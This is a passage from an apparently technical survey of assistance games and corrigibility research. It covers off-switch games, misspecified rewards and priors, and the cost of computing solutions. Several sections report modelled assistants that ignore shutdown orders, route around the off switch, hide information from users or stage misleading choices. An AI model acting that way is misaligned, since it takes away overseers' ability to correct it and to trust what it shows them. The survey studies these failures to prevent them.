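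Emmons and colleagues also prove that, in optimal play, the assistant doesn't need interfering actions if it has no private information or can tell the human everything it knows. In another example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine that isn't keeping logs, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment is then worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without a log, the human's best choice is not to run the experiment, which gives a payoff of 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only when the installation worked, and the average payoff is 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding by Lang and colleagues that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages.

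An assistant may also interfere to learn her preferences. Suppose she has to choose between two computers that both use ordinary processors (CPUs). To learn whether she generally prefers machines with graphics processors (GPUs), the assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine and see which she picks. She loses little now, and the assistant can choose better for her later. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But a user who trusts what the screen shows would believe something false. The assistant doesn't need this trick if she can tell it her preferences.

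Human error can be another reason to withhold information, even if neither player has private information. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better, so a human who reads it expects that setting to be worth 4. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 earns about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The summary does better because the Boltzmann rule makes her err more when she knows that only 1 is at stake, so the result is weak evidence about people reading real manuals.

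Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice between five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The simulated human saw only the first number, and the assistant saw the second for some of the products. The assistant could hide products from her but not tell her anything. When she chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, effectively choosing for her. When she was more rational, hiding too many products made poor use of what she knew. An assistant with no private information did worse with each additional product it hid. The more private information it had, the more it could gain by hiding some products.

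### Making deference outrank the task

Nayebi's assistant, which defers even when it is sure of the goal, maximizes a weighted sum of five scores. The weights below are one choice that meets Nayebi's conditions for the first file game, if any side effect receives the full penalty of 1:

| Score | How it works | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 23 |
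| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch stays as usable as before, otherwise negative | 13 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 12 |
| Low impact | 0 if other things worth preserving are unaffected, down to −1 | 11 |
| Task | the ordinary payoff, here between −5 and 5 | 1 |

Acting instead of waiting lowers the total by 2 × 23 = 46, and the assistant could gain at most 45 in return (24 from truthfulness, 11 from low impact and 10 from the task). The assistant therefore always waits, whatever each player knows and however irrational the human is. This rules out the reversals that Garber and colleagues found.

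Always waiting earns only 1 in the file game if the players can't communicate, but Nayebi's version allows messages. If the assistant tells the human which code it has, she can decide correctly in all four cases, and they earn 2. But the objective doesn't guarantee that the assistant will tell her. Saying nothing counts as truthful, and Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can omit crucial information. The assistant chooses the most useful message only from those with the least impact, so if only one message has the least impact, the assistant has to send that one.

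Deference also doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi gives the example of an action worth −2 when shutdown is worth −1. If the assistant waits and the human approves everything, the result is −2. To prove that the human benefits on average, Nayebi assumes that she always presses the switch when shutdown is better given what she knows, and that shutdown does no harm on average. Both assumptions could hold in the warehouse, and the operator could still approve the grasp under the broken shelf, because it looks worth 49 to her. A robot with Nayebi's objective would have to leave the decision to her rather than cancel the grasp itself, because switching itself off also scores −1.

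The five scores also have to be accurate. Nayebi proves an upper limit on how often an assistant with learned scores will act without approval, lie or have an avoidable impact. With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in the truthfulness score pushes that limit above 100%, so the limit guarantees nothing. With weights of 300, 200, 150, 100 and 1, the same error gives a limit of about 13%, if the assistant otherwise plans perfectly.

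Tasks with many steps are harder still, because a large enough later reward could make up for a violation now. Nayebi's proof needs either a cap on rewards or a discount factor below 1/3 even in the best case. At 1/3, a reward five steps away counts for less than half a percent of its value, which would make the assistant almost indifferent to the outcome of a long project. The paper includes no experiments, and it lists measuring honesty and impact over several-hour sessions as an unsolved problem.

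In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) claims to make nearly any goal corrigible without a loss of performance. With this method, the assistant pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal at no cost, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them. Hudson tested the method in grid worlds and by prompting language models.

### An assistant that reads more than its user

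In the file game, each player lacks one fact. An assistant that searches the web or reads an entire codebase may know thousands of things its user doesn't, but she still knows more about what she wants. This becomes normal as assistants take on longer tasks. Emmons and colleagues expect people to observe less and less of what their assistants do. They mention a model that could already take in about 100,000 lines of code at once.

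The assistant could remove the problem by telling her everything if, as the proofs assume, messages were free and she understood them. But people use such assistants largely to avoid reading all that material. Any summary short enough to be useful leaves most of it out, so the assistant has to choose what she sees before she decides.

In Tong's software version of the warehouse example, a non-technical chief executive supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the login system and discovers that this would expose a hidden bug. If she sees only the proposal, the agent could ask her permission every time and still get approval for the harmful change. Counting how often a large assistant asks or waits is therefore a poor test of whether its user is in control. A better test would also check whether the user had the information needed to say no.

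## What happens when the model of the human or the set of goals is wrong

In a toy problem, the same person designs the game and the assistant. The designer includes the true goal among those the assistant considers, gives the assistant a sensible prior over them, and makes the simulated human follow the formula that the assistant uses to interpret her. With real users, any of these assumptions can be wrong. Researchers call such an error *misspecification*, and some kinds remove the assistant's reason to defer in the very cases where the human needs to stop it.

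### A goal that is not on the list

Suppose the human in the kitchen wants carrot cake, but the assistant's list of possible goals contains only soup and curry. She fetches carrots six evenings in a row while the assistant watches. It assumes, as before, that β = 1, so it expects carrots 27% of the time from someone who wants soup and 12% of the time from someone who wants curry. Each evening multiplies the odds in favour of soup by about 2.26. After six evenings the odds are about 132 to 1, and the assistant is just over 99% sure that she wants soup.

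The assistant can now either cook at once or wait and give her a chance to stop it. As in the off-switch game, the right dish is worth +10 and the wrong one −10. Because the assistant is 99% sure that soup is the right dish, it waits only if it thinks she errs less than 1% of the time. If it thinks she errs 2% of the time, it values waiting at 9.7 and cooking at 9.8, so it cooks at once for an expected gain of 0.1. But soup is actually worth −10 to her. Had the assistant waited, she would have stopped it 98% of the time, and the average loss would have been 0.2.

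Objecting doesn't help her much. According to the assistant's model, an objection is 49 times as likely if she doesn't want soup as if she does. One objection lowers its belief in soup to 67%, and a second lowers it to 4% if the assistant treats the two as independent. Curry is the only other dish on the list, so the assistant would then be 96% sure that she wants curry.

A prior that excludes the truth has the same effect as a missing goal, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A very small prior is much less harmful. Suppose the assistant gives carrot cake a probability of 1 in 1,000 and expects a person to fetch carrots 88% of the time if they want the cake. The probability it gives carrot cake then rises to 71% after six evenings and 96% after eight.

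### A wrong rationality parameter

An error in β can mislead the assistant even if the true goal is on the list. Suppose the human wants curry and her β is 1, so she fetches carrots 12% of the time. The assistant assumes that β is 2, so it expects carrots 12% of the time from someone who wants soup and only 2% of the time from someone who wants curry. Over many evenings, her behaviour matches what the assistant expects from someone who wants soup. Starting from even odds, it takes about 35 evenings on average to become 99% sure that she wants soup.

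The assistant can't tell a careless person who wants curry from a careful one who wants soup, because the Boltzmann formula only uses β multiplied by the rewards. Fetching carrots instead of onions loses 1 point if the person wants soup and 2 if she wants curry. Doubling β while halving the loss leaves her behaviour unchanged.

Milli and colleagues prove that when the goal is a list of weights that can take any values, an assistant that acts on its maximum likelihood estimate chooses the same actions whatever β it assumes. If its β is twice the true value, its estimated weights are half as large, and halving every weight doesn't change which action is best. The kitchen example has only two goals, with fixed rewards, so the assistant can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the weights, and the error changes its choice of dish instead. Even in Milli and colleagues' model, a wrong β can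 change the actions of an assistant that uses the full Bayesian calculation, because its prior favours weights of some sizes over others.

Boltzmann's formula can also be the wrong kind of model altogether, as when an assistant expects a lesson from someone who isn't teaching.

### A sign error in the reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) examines what happens when the reward function is wrong. As in Milli and colleagues' work, the human gives orders and the assistant decides whether to follow them. The goal θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1.

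In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the assistant calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This gives 2 or 54, which is always more than 1. The assistant has the correct prior over θ and learns from the human's orders, but nothing it could learn would change its choice, because the risky action looks better under both goals on its list. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in each of them lowers the average result by 2.5. Nobody can earn more than 2 in this game, so the human loses on average whatever she orders.

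Carey then adds a way to shut the assistant down after it has started on the risky action, which is worth 0, and tries several repairs:

| Change to the game | What an assistant with the sign error does | Can the human gain on average? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The human can order a shutdown | Ignores the order, because continuing seems worth at least 2 | No |
| Separate code forces it to obey a shutdown order | Shuts down | Yes |
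| The same, but it can take a route on which the order isn't available | Takes that route | No |
| Shutting down earns it a large reward | Shuts down, but so does an assistant without the error | No, the result is 0 |
| Shutting down earns it what it expected from continuing, and the detour costs a little | Accepts shutdown | Yes |
| The same, but the detour pays a little | Takes the detour | No |

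In the second row, the human can order the safe action and shut the assistant down if it takes the risky one anyway. This earns 1 from a working assistant and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. The third row fails because the assistant knows that the human sometimes orders a shutdown by mistake, and it can only be sure of preventing this by avoiding the place where she can give the order. The last two rows use a simple version of *utility indifference*. It works only if the detour lowers the assistant's reward, and Carey points out that an assistant might instead gain a little by finding another use for the switch's parts or computing resources.

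Carey's games show that a proof which assumes a correct reward function gives no protection when that function is wrong. They don't show how often such errors would occur or how much harm they would do, because Carey chose the probabilities and payoffs to produce these failures. Carey adds that, with trivial changes to the games, a wrong prior would cause the same failures, and that a wrong discount rate could cause related ones.

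Carey also criticises the trial period that Milli and colleagues propose, in which the assistant obeys at first and checks how well it would have predicted the human's orders. Suppose the human can order a good action or a bad one, but the assistant's software treats them as the same action and always carries out the bad one. If she orders the good one every time, the assistant concludes that its predictions are perfect, ends the trial and keeps carrying out the bad one, which means it never shuts down if shutting down was the good action.

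Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, so that it works even if the prior, the reward function and the list of actions contain errors. But the table shows that such a module isn't enough by itself. The rest of the assistant must also have no reason to remove or avoid it, and Carey leaves open how to design such an assistant.

### Small changes to the off-switch game

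In Carey's games the assistant is wrong about the human's reward. Freedman and Gleave, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, keep the assistant's model correct and change the off-switch game. They examine the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that her feedback is free.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and there are two actions, *a* worth −1 and *b* worth 1. The assistant proposes *a*, and the human tells it to shut down. The assistant correctly concludes that *a* isn't worth doing. In a one-round game it would shut down, but here it has 99 rounds left in which *b* might be useful. Even if it gives *b* only a 1% chance of being worth 1, and expects the human to veto *b* otherwise, staying on has an expected value of 0.99. So it does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes *b* in the next one.

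Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown. If she orders a shutdown anyway, the assistant can infer that she has no use for *b* either, so it no longer has a reason to stay on. The fix depends on the assistant's model of the human, because the assistant has to believe that she would have said "wait" if she had wanted it to continue.

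Longer games also make the human less reliable, because she has to judge whole plans instead of single actions. Freedman and Gleave consider a human who wrongly orders a shutdown 10% of the time, and expect the error rate to grow with the length of the plan. If she has a 2% chance of misjudging each step, and one misjudged step makes her verdict wrong, she will misjudge about a third of 20-step plans. An assistant that accounts for this has reason to ignore her on long plans even when it is only moderately confident that the plan is good.

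One proposal is for the assistant to ask the human to approve small steps one at a time. But then the number of questions grows with the length of the task. A household robot that asks before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be useless, so the best assistant skips some questions and sometimes acts without giving the human a chance to stop it.

Freedman and Gleave conclude that deference in these games is very sensitive to the assumptions, but they don't regard every failure to defer as dangerous. The assistants that ignored a shutdown order mostly paused or waited for more information, and were unlikely to go ahead with the plan the human had rejected. This is better than in Carey's games, where the assistant carries out the harmful action against the human's orders.

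One commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that human error matters less than misspecification, because an assistant with an exact model of the human's errors can still learn what she wants from what she does. The commenter also doubts that small steps are safe to approve, since someone who approves each bit a machine sends over the internet has no idea what the bits will do.

In the comments, Gleave gives the related example of an assistant convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. If she says she wants chocolate, it may conclude that she is embarrassed by her plain tastes. A sufficiently confident assistant can explain away any correction if its human model includes a reason for her to say things she doesn't mean.

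### Broader priors and slower learning

The obvious remedy is to list more goals. This could work, since a prior of 1 in 1,000 was enough in the carrot cake example. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, including extra features also worked better than missing some, but there were only about ten features. Carey objects that no computer can reason over all possible worlds and all possible reward functions, so designers will have to take shortcuts, any of which can leave something out.

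Another remedy, also raised in the comments on Freedman and Gleave's post, is to update more cautiously than Bayes' rule prescribes when the model may be wrong. If the assistant in the kitchen gave each observation half its normal weight, six evenings of carrots would make it 92% sure of soup, and it would still wait for a human who errs 2% of the time. But after twelve evenings it would again be over 99% sure. Slower learning gives the human more time to object, but it doesn't add carrot cake to the assistant's list of possible goals.

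### Noticing that no goal fits

The assistant had some evidence that something was wrong. Under its model, six evenings of carrots have a probability of about 1 in 2,600 if she wants soup, and far less if she wants curry. Somebody fetching ingredients at random would produce the same run 1 time in 64. But the assistant used Bayes' rule, which compared the two explanations with each other and didn't test whether either fit the evidence well.

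An assistant can use this by treating β as unknown and inferring it along with the goal. Suppose it considers only β = 0 and β = 1, and initially thinks them equally likely. After the six evenings it is 99% sure that β is 0, which would mean that none of its goals explains what she is doing, and it gives soup a probability of only 51%.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues tested this idea on a robot arm with seven joints. Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. The robot considered nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and 19 ways of weighting three features, including the distances to the table and the laptop.

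When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of the three features, the robot correctly inferred a low β for every goal. But from a different starting position, some of the movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the goal was to avoid the laptop. The method can only detect a missing goal if the human acts in a way that doesn't fit any listed goal.

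The opposite error occurred too. The best way to keep the cup close to the table, by the robot's measure, was to lower it at once and then move it along just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot treated as noise, so it needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the goal clearly.

In a separate study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it was moving. The robot compared how hard they pushed with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knew about. An inefficient push suggested the person was trying to change something else, so the robot learned less from it. This led to significantly less false learning than a fixed β in the two tasks where the relevant feature was missing, and made no significant difference in the two where it was present. Participants also reported that the robot made fewer unwanted changes, though they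 didn't feel it understood the task any better.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell a missing goal from a wrong model of the human, since both make the human look irrational. The method should also work less well with a longer list of goals, because a longer list is more likely to include one that fits a few observations by chance. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the method with a broader prior. The tests covered only simple arm movements with a few features.

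When β is low, the human seems to act at random, so an assistant that defers only because of what it might learn has little reason to wait for her decision. If the kitchen assistant applies its new belief about β to the off switch too, waiting and cooking soup are both worth about 0.12, so it has almost no reason to prefer waiting. Its designers would have to add a rule that it stops or asks for help when its confidence is low. The robot arm's rule was to keep its previous belief, which is sensible for a stray push but not for a shutdown order. Bobu and colleagues also suggest switching to a richer set of goals when confidence is low, but they didn't test this.

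### A sound theorem with an overconfident belief

So far the assistant has applied Bayes' rule exactly to a faulty model. An assistant with a correct model can reach the same false certainty if it can only approximate the calculation.

Suppose an assistant's prior correctly covers 10,000 equally likely goals, but its solver can track only 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The solver will then drop the true goal 90% of the time, even though the designer included it. When that happens, the assistant's belief concentrates on whichever of the remaining goals best fits the evidence as it comes in.

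A neural network that estimates the belief directly can also be overconfident, for instance if it was trained on simulated humans whose goals were easier to infer than those of real humans. The off-switch theorem still holds, but it applies to the probability the assistant uses rather than the one the evidence supports.

Small errors in belief make a large difference when the assistant is nearly certain. If the evidence supports a belief of 0.94 but the network reports 0.99, the assistant no longer has a reason to wait for a person who errs 3% of the time. The single-guess assistant that Benavoli and colleagues simulated is the extreme case, because its belief is 1 and it has no reason to wait for anyone.

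Users would soon notice an error that makes the assistant ask too often, but they might not notice one that makes it ask too rarely until it does something wrong. Designers can check for overconfidence by comparing the probabilities the network assigns to possible goals with how often those goals turn out to be correct. However, this requires people whose true goals the designers know, and it provides little evidence about goals that none of those people had.

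### Learning to cook with people

The best-known evidence that a wrong human model harms real cooperation comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for 20 points. Both players know that the goal is to serve soup, so the study tests the human model but not the set of goals.

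At the time, a common way to train game-playing agents was *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This had worked well in competitive games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues argue that cooperation is different, because a partner's mistake makes both players lose, while an opponent's mistake leaves the agent better off than it expected. In their small example, an agent that counts on a perfect partner goes for a reward of 8 and gets 1.

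The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchen layouts, with 12 to 17 usable games for each. They used half of the data to train a network to imitate people's moves, a method called *behaviour cloning*, and then trained an agent to play well with that imitation. They used the other half to train a second imitation as the test partner. Agents trained through self-play scored very well when paired with themselves but far worse with the test partner. The agent trained with the first imitation did much better with the test partner than the self-play agents did.

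Sixty people then played with one of three agents each. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the agent trained by self-play and the agent trained in a population of other agents. It was ahead in three layouts and about level with the better of the other two agents in the rest, where the model imitated human play poorly. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because real people adapt. In one layout, the self-play agents kept going round a central counter in a particular direction, repeatedly colliding with people until the people gave way.

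The researchers also tried an agent that planned its moves by near-optimal search instead of learning them. It did well when it had the exact model of its partner. When they gave it the other imitation as its model instead, it got stuck in loops, even though both imitations came from people playing the same game. Reinforcement learning performed much better under the same mismatch. A more exact solution isn't necessarily safer, because it can depend on details of the human model that are wrong.

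Later work changed which partners an agent meets in training. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that their agent did better simply because its partner was less predictable, but they expected that a varied enough set of partners might recover most of the loss. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on many ways of dividing the work and tested it with 25 people in the layout with the central counter. It was the only agent tested that scored above 3.25, the average for people playing with an expert human partner, though the evidence for this was fairly weak (p = 0.045). The participants followed several conventions, so a single model of the average player would have missed some of them.

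Training with varied partners doesn't help if they all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) added tomatoes to the game and considered a human who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. An agent trained with a diverse set of partners put onions in her pot, which made the soup worthless. This resembles the missing-goal example, since the agent had practised with many styles of play but not with that preference. The paper proposes training agents on the assumption that people have such biases.

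Carroll and colleagues also proposed that agents adapt to their partner during play. *CooT* (2025) takes this approach and includes a study in which people played with seven different agents in each of three layouts. But many tests still use simulated partners. *BCR-DRL* (2024) evaluated its agents with the imitations from 2019, which can't adapt to their partner as real people do.

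## Why exact solutions stay small

Even if the assistant's model of the human is correct and its list of goals is complete, exact methods can compute what the assistant should do only in games with a few goals, actions and steps. The best response and the optimal joint policy are hard to compute for different reasons, but both become much easier to compute if people's actions quickly reveal what they want.

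### The coordinator's lookup tables

Finding the best pair of policies is a special case of a problem in which several players share a reward but each sees different things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the general problem is NEXP-complete and that general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. Roughly speaking, each player has to plan for everything the others might have seen. An assistance game is easier because the human's only private information is her goal, which never changes.

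The imagined coordinator takes advantage of this by giving the human a lookup table from goals to actions. The idea comes from control theory. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) describes it for any group of controllers that share part of their information. The coordinator gives each controller a rule for turning its private information into an action.

A table has one entry per goal, and each entry can be any of the human's actions. The coordinator also picks the assistant's action, so its number of choices at each step is

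|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴬ|

If the two players in the kitchen acted at the same time, this number would be 2² × 3 = 12. With ten goals and six actions for each player, it would be 6¹⁰ × 6 = 6¹¹, or about 363 million. Each additional goal would multiply it by six.

That is only one step, and a longer game needs *conditional plans*, which say what to do now and how to continue after each action the human might take. If there are N plans for the remaining steps, adding a step at the front gives (number of choices) × N^|Aᴴ| plans. The 12 choices in the kitchen produce 12 one-step plans, 1,728 two-step plans and about 36 million three-step plans. *Value iteration*, the standard exact method, builds plans backward from the end of the game. It discards plans that are never best, but it has to generate them first.

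### Taking the tables out of the search

Malik and colleagues realised that the solver doesn't need to search through the human's tables. Suppose the assistant's plan is already fixed, including its response to each of her actions. Let Q(θ, a) be the total reward if her goal is θ and she takes action a. A table δ is then worth Σ b(θ) Q(θ, δ(θ)) on average, where b is the assistant's belief. The entry for soup affects only the soup term and the entry for curry only the curry term, so the solver can fill in each entry separately:

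max_δ Σ b(θ) Q(θ, δ(θ)) = Σ b(θ) maxₐ Q(θ, a)

With ten goals and six actions, the algorithm has to check 60 numbers, one for each pair of goal and human action, instead of 60 million tables that each assign an action to every goal. It already has these numbers, because value iteration stores what each plan is worth for every combination of state and goal. The number of choices per step falls from 363 million to six, one for each action the assistant can take.

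The solution is still an optimal joint policy, because the human could match or improve on any excluded table by changing an entry. Her action may also be a signal, as when she fetches carrots to show that she wants soup. Q already includes the signal's effect, because the assistant's response to carrots is part of the plan. The argument requires her to know the state and the goal, because otherwise she couldn't tell which action is best.

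The new method can also handle human error. The coordinator's solution assumes that the human always follows her table, but Malik and colleagues can replace the maximum over Q-values with any rule that turns Q-values into action probabilities, such as the Boltzmann rule.

One test of the new method used a cooking game in which each recipe calls for a certain number of units of each ingredient. At each step, both players prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing, and they earn a reward of 1 if they end up with the right recipe. With two ingredients and two recipes, ordinary value iteration took 4.4 seconds and the new method took 0.07 seconds. With three recipes, the times were 395 and 0.11 seconds, making the new method about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, value iteration ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes, while the new method solved the game with six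 recipes in 0.31 seconds.

### The cost that remains

Adding ingredients slowed both methods down much more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds and the old one hadn't finished after two hours.

The formula for the number of plans explains the difference. An extra recipe only lengthens the list of values for each plan. An extra ingredient gives the human another action, which raises the exponent in N^|Aᴴ|, and the new method doesn't change that exponent. In the example with ten goals and six actions each, there are 279,936 two-step plans and 6⁴³, or about 3 × 10³³, three-step plans. The coordinator would have had 6⁴⁷³ three-step plans, but even 6⁴³ is too many for any computer to list. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore looked for games that a single step can solve.

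Malik and colleagues also built their change into two approximate solvers. *Point-based value iteration* computes plans for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them. In an hour, the standard version found no plan worth more than 0 for a game with five ingredients, while the new version reached the highest possible value with up to seven. *POMCP* simulates many possible continuations of the game and concentrates on the promising ones. With four recipes and four ingredients, the new version reached an average value of 0.63 after 30,000 simulations, compared with 0.43 for the standard one. One of the games they solved had about 10 billion states.

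The guarantees for these solvers are much weaker than their actual results. For point-based value iteration, the error is at most (Rₘₐₓ − Rₘᵢₙ) ε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest distance between a belief the assistant could reach and the nearest belief in the sample. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.95, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 requires ε to be below 0.00025. With two goals, about 4,000 evenly spaced beliefs would be enough, but with ten goals the beliefs fill a nine-dimensional space, and covering all of it that finely is infeasible. A solver with a few hundred well-chosen beliefs may still do well, but the bound is too loose to prove it.

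The difficulty of computing solutions also limited what Malik and colleagues could test with people. In a pilot study, 12 participants each cooked with two virtual assistants. One used the joint solution and expected participants to teach, while the other assumed it was watching an expert. Participants were told which was which. Every game was two steps long, because longer games would have required POMCP, whose solutions might have varied in quality. The assistant that expected teaching did significantly better with five possible recipes, but no better with two, three or four.

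Even with an exact solution to the game, the assistant still depended on the human. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, the pair cooked the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she made Boltzmann errors.

### Hard even with a fixed human

Finding a best response requires no tables, because the human's policy is given. Fern and colleagues prove that the problem is still PSPACE-complete, even if the world itself involves no chance. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for them, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

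The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance game. The two players take turns setting variables to true or false, the human by coin toss and the assistant by choice. The human's goal is a condition picked at random from a list, and the reward is 1 if it holds at the end. The assistant can guarantee the reward only if it can satisfy every condition on the list, however the coins land.

Suppose the conditions are that at least one of x₁ and x₂ is true and at least one is false, and the human sets x₁ first. The assistant can satisfy both conditions by giving x₂ the opposite value. With hundreds of variables and conditions, deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

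The human in this proof has a goal but acts at random, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal until the game is over. Few people behave this way. Fern and colleagues call such games "quite pathological" compared with those a real assistant is likely to face, and they look for restrictions that make the problem easier.

In one restricted version, the assistant offers help with one action before each of the human's moves, for example by opening a door she might want to go through. If she thinks the action is good, she takes it and the pair gains 1. Otherwise she ignores the offer and loses nothing. Finding optimal play is still PSPACE-complete in general, but the assistant can come close to optimal with a simple rule, which is to offer the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their prior probabilities.

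The assistant offers the action that suits the largest share, p, of the remaining probability over her goals. If she does something else, her goal must be one that the offered action didn't suit, and those goals have a share of 1 − p. Her goal must also be one that her actual choice suits, and those have a share of at most p, since the assistant offered the action with the largest share. Either p or 1 − p is at most a half, so every rejected offer eliminates at least half of the remaining probability.

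With 226 equally likely goals, she can therefore reject at most seven offers. Even with 10⁴⁰⁰, she could reject only about 1,300. The evidence needed to find a goal grows slowly with the number of goals, but the assistant would still need a way to calculate which action suits most of them.

### Looking one step ahead

For games outside this restricted class, Fern and colleagues use the QMDP approximation, as CLIPS does. It requires solving the game for each goal, which can take too long in a large game. One alternative is a *rollout*, which repeatedly simulates the human finishing the task alone after the assistant's action and averages the results.

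Twelve graduate students tried the method in two games. In the first, they crossed a grid of rooms to fetch something while the assistant opened doors for them. The assistant saved them 55% of their actions with rollouts. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the second game, a kitchen with eight recipes, the assistant saved 64%.

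The researchers then added a search over future beliefs and tested it with simulated users. In the door game, looking three steps ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but each decision took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen it made no significant difference.

Their third test used records of 810 times someone opened or saved a file. The assistant suggested three of 226 folders and revised its suggestions after each click by a simulated user. The user needed 1.23 clicks per file on average, compared with 1.37 with an existing folder predictor and 2.6 with the Windows default. An exact solver would have had to consider more than 5 million possible sets of suggestions at each step.

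Short-sighted rules did well in these tests because people revealed their goals just by pursuing them. The tests didn't include questions, and QMDP assigns no value to asking them. Fern and colleagues expect a little lookahead to be enough to handle questions, but they didn't try it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared QMDP with another shortcut, in which the assistant draws one goal at random from its belief and acts as if that goal were certain. The random draw was less safe when the quickest route to the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable. But in one problem where CLIPS had inferred the wrong goal, QMDP failed, while the assistant using the random draw sometimes helped appropriately.

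### An efficient algorithm and its ceiling

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues return to the joint problem, but in a game of separate rounds in which the human and the assistant each take one action. They begin with the same kind of simplification as Malik and colleagues. Once the assistant's reply to every human action is fixed, the human's best action for each goal follows directly, so they only have to search the assistant's |Aᴬ|^|Aᴴ| policies.

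This remaining search is hard even for a single round. Suppose the human's action has no effect except as a signal, and she has only two signals. The assistant can then use at most two different replies. Say there are six equally likely goals, and each dish satisfies some of them:

- dish A satisfies goals 1, 2, 3 and 4;
- dish B satisfies goals 1, 2 and 5;
- dish C satisfies goals 3, 4 and 6.

A greedy solver picks A first because it satisfies the most goals. Adding B or C then brings the total to five. The best choice is B and C, which together satisfy all six.

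With many dishes and signals, this is the *maximum coverage problem*. A greedy choice always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best choice would. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to prove that no efficient learning algorithm for assistance games can guarantee more than 63% of the best joint reward unless RP = NP, which would mean that every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. Few computer scientists believe this.

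The paper's own algorithms reach this limit. They rely on *submodularity*, here meaning that the more replies the assistant already has, the less another one helps. The human runs a planner that uses the goals so far to compute a policy for both players, and she plays her half. The assistant doesn't see this policy, so it learns by trial and error, separately for each human action, which reply earns the most. The planner has to change its policy rarely, and the assistant has to adapt quickly when it does.

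*Regret* is the amount by which the players' total reward over T rounds falls short of 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree before the game on a code that lets the human communicate a new policy to the assistant through a sequence of actions, the rate improves to T^(1/2), and halving the shortfall per round takes about four times as many rounds.

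These bounds describe the very long run, and they also depend on the number of actions. If each player has six actions and the unspecified constant factor is 1, the T^(3/4) bound is larger than T until well over a trillion rounds have passed. Since a round is worth at most 1, the bound gives no information before then. Under the same assumptions, the T^(1/2) bound becomes informative after about 200 million rounds. Learning could be much faster in practice, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

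The theorem also covers a narrower game than the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined. Each round is independent, so the assistant can't make a pie crust in advance and doesn't have to avoid lasting damage. Unlike in the standard game, the assistant sees the reward after each round. If it learns how much the human liked each meal, it has less reason to ask her what she likes. The theorem also requires the human to run her own half of the algorithm.

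The human's goal can change between rounds, but not in response to what the players have done. With three goals and two human actions, an opponent who chose the goals as the game went on could keep any pair of learners at least a sixth of a point per round behind the best fixed policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions with a fixed goal, and assistants with private information, to future work.

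Guaranteeing 63% of the best score also doesn't ensure that the assistant asks questions. In the two-goal example where asking subtracts 2, we can rescale the payoffs so that the worst result is 0 and the best is 1. At p = 0.7, asking then scores 0.91 and acting at once scores 0.73, so an assistant that never asked would get 80% of the best score. The theorem doesn't cover this game, but any solver with a similar guarantee could satisfy that guarantee without asking.

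### How large the solved games are

| Game | Possible goals | World states | Actions (human; assistant) | Solver |
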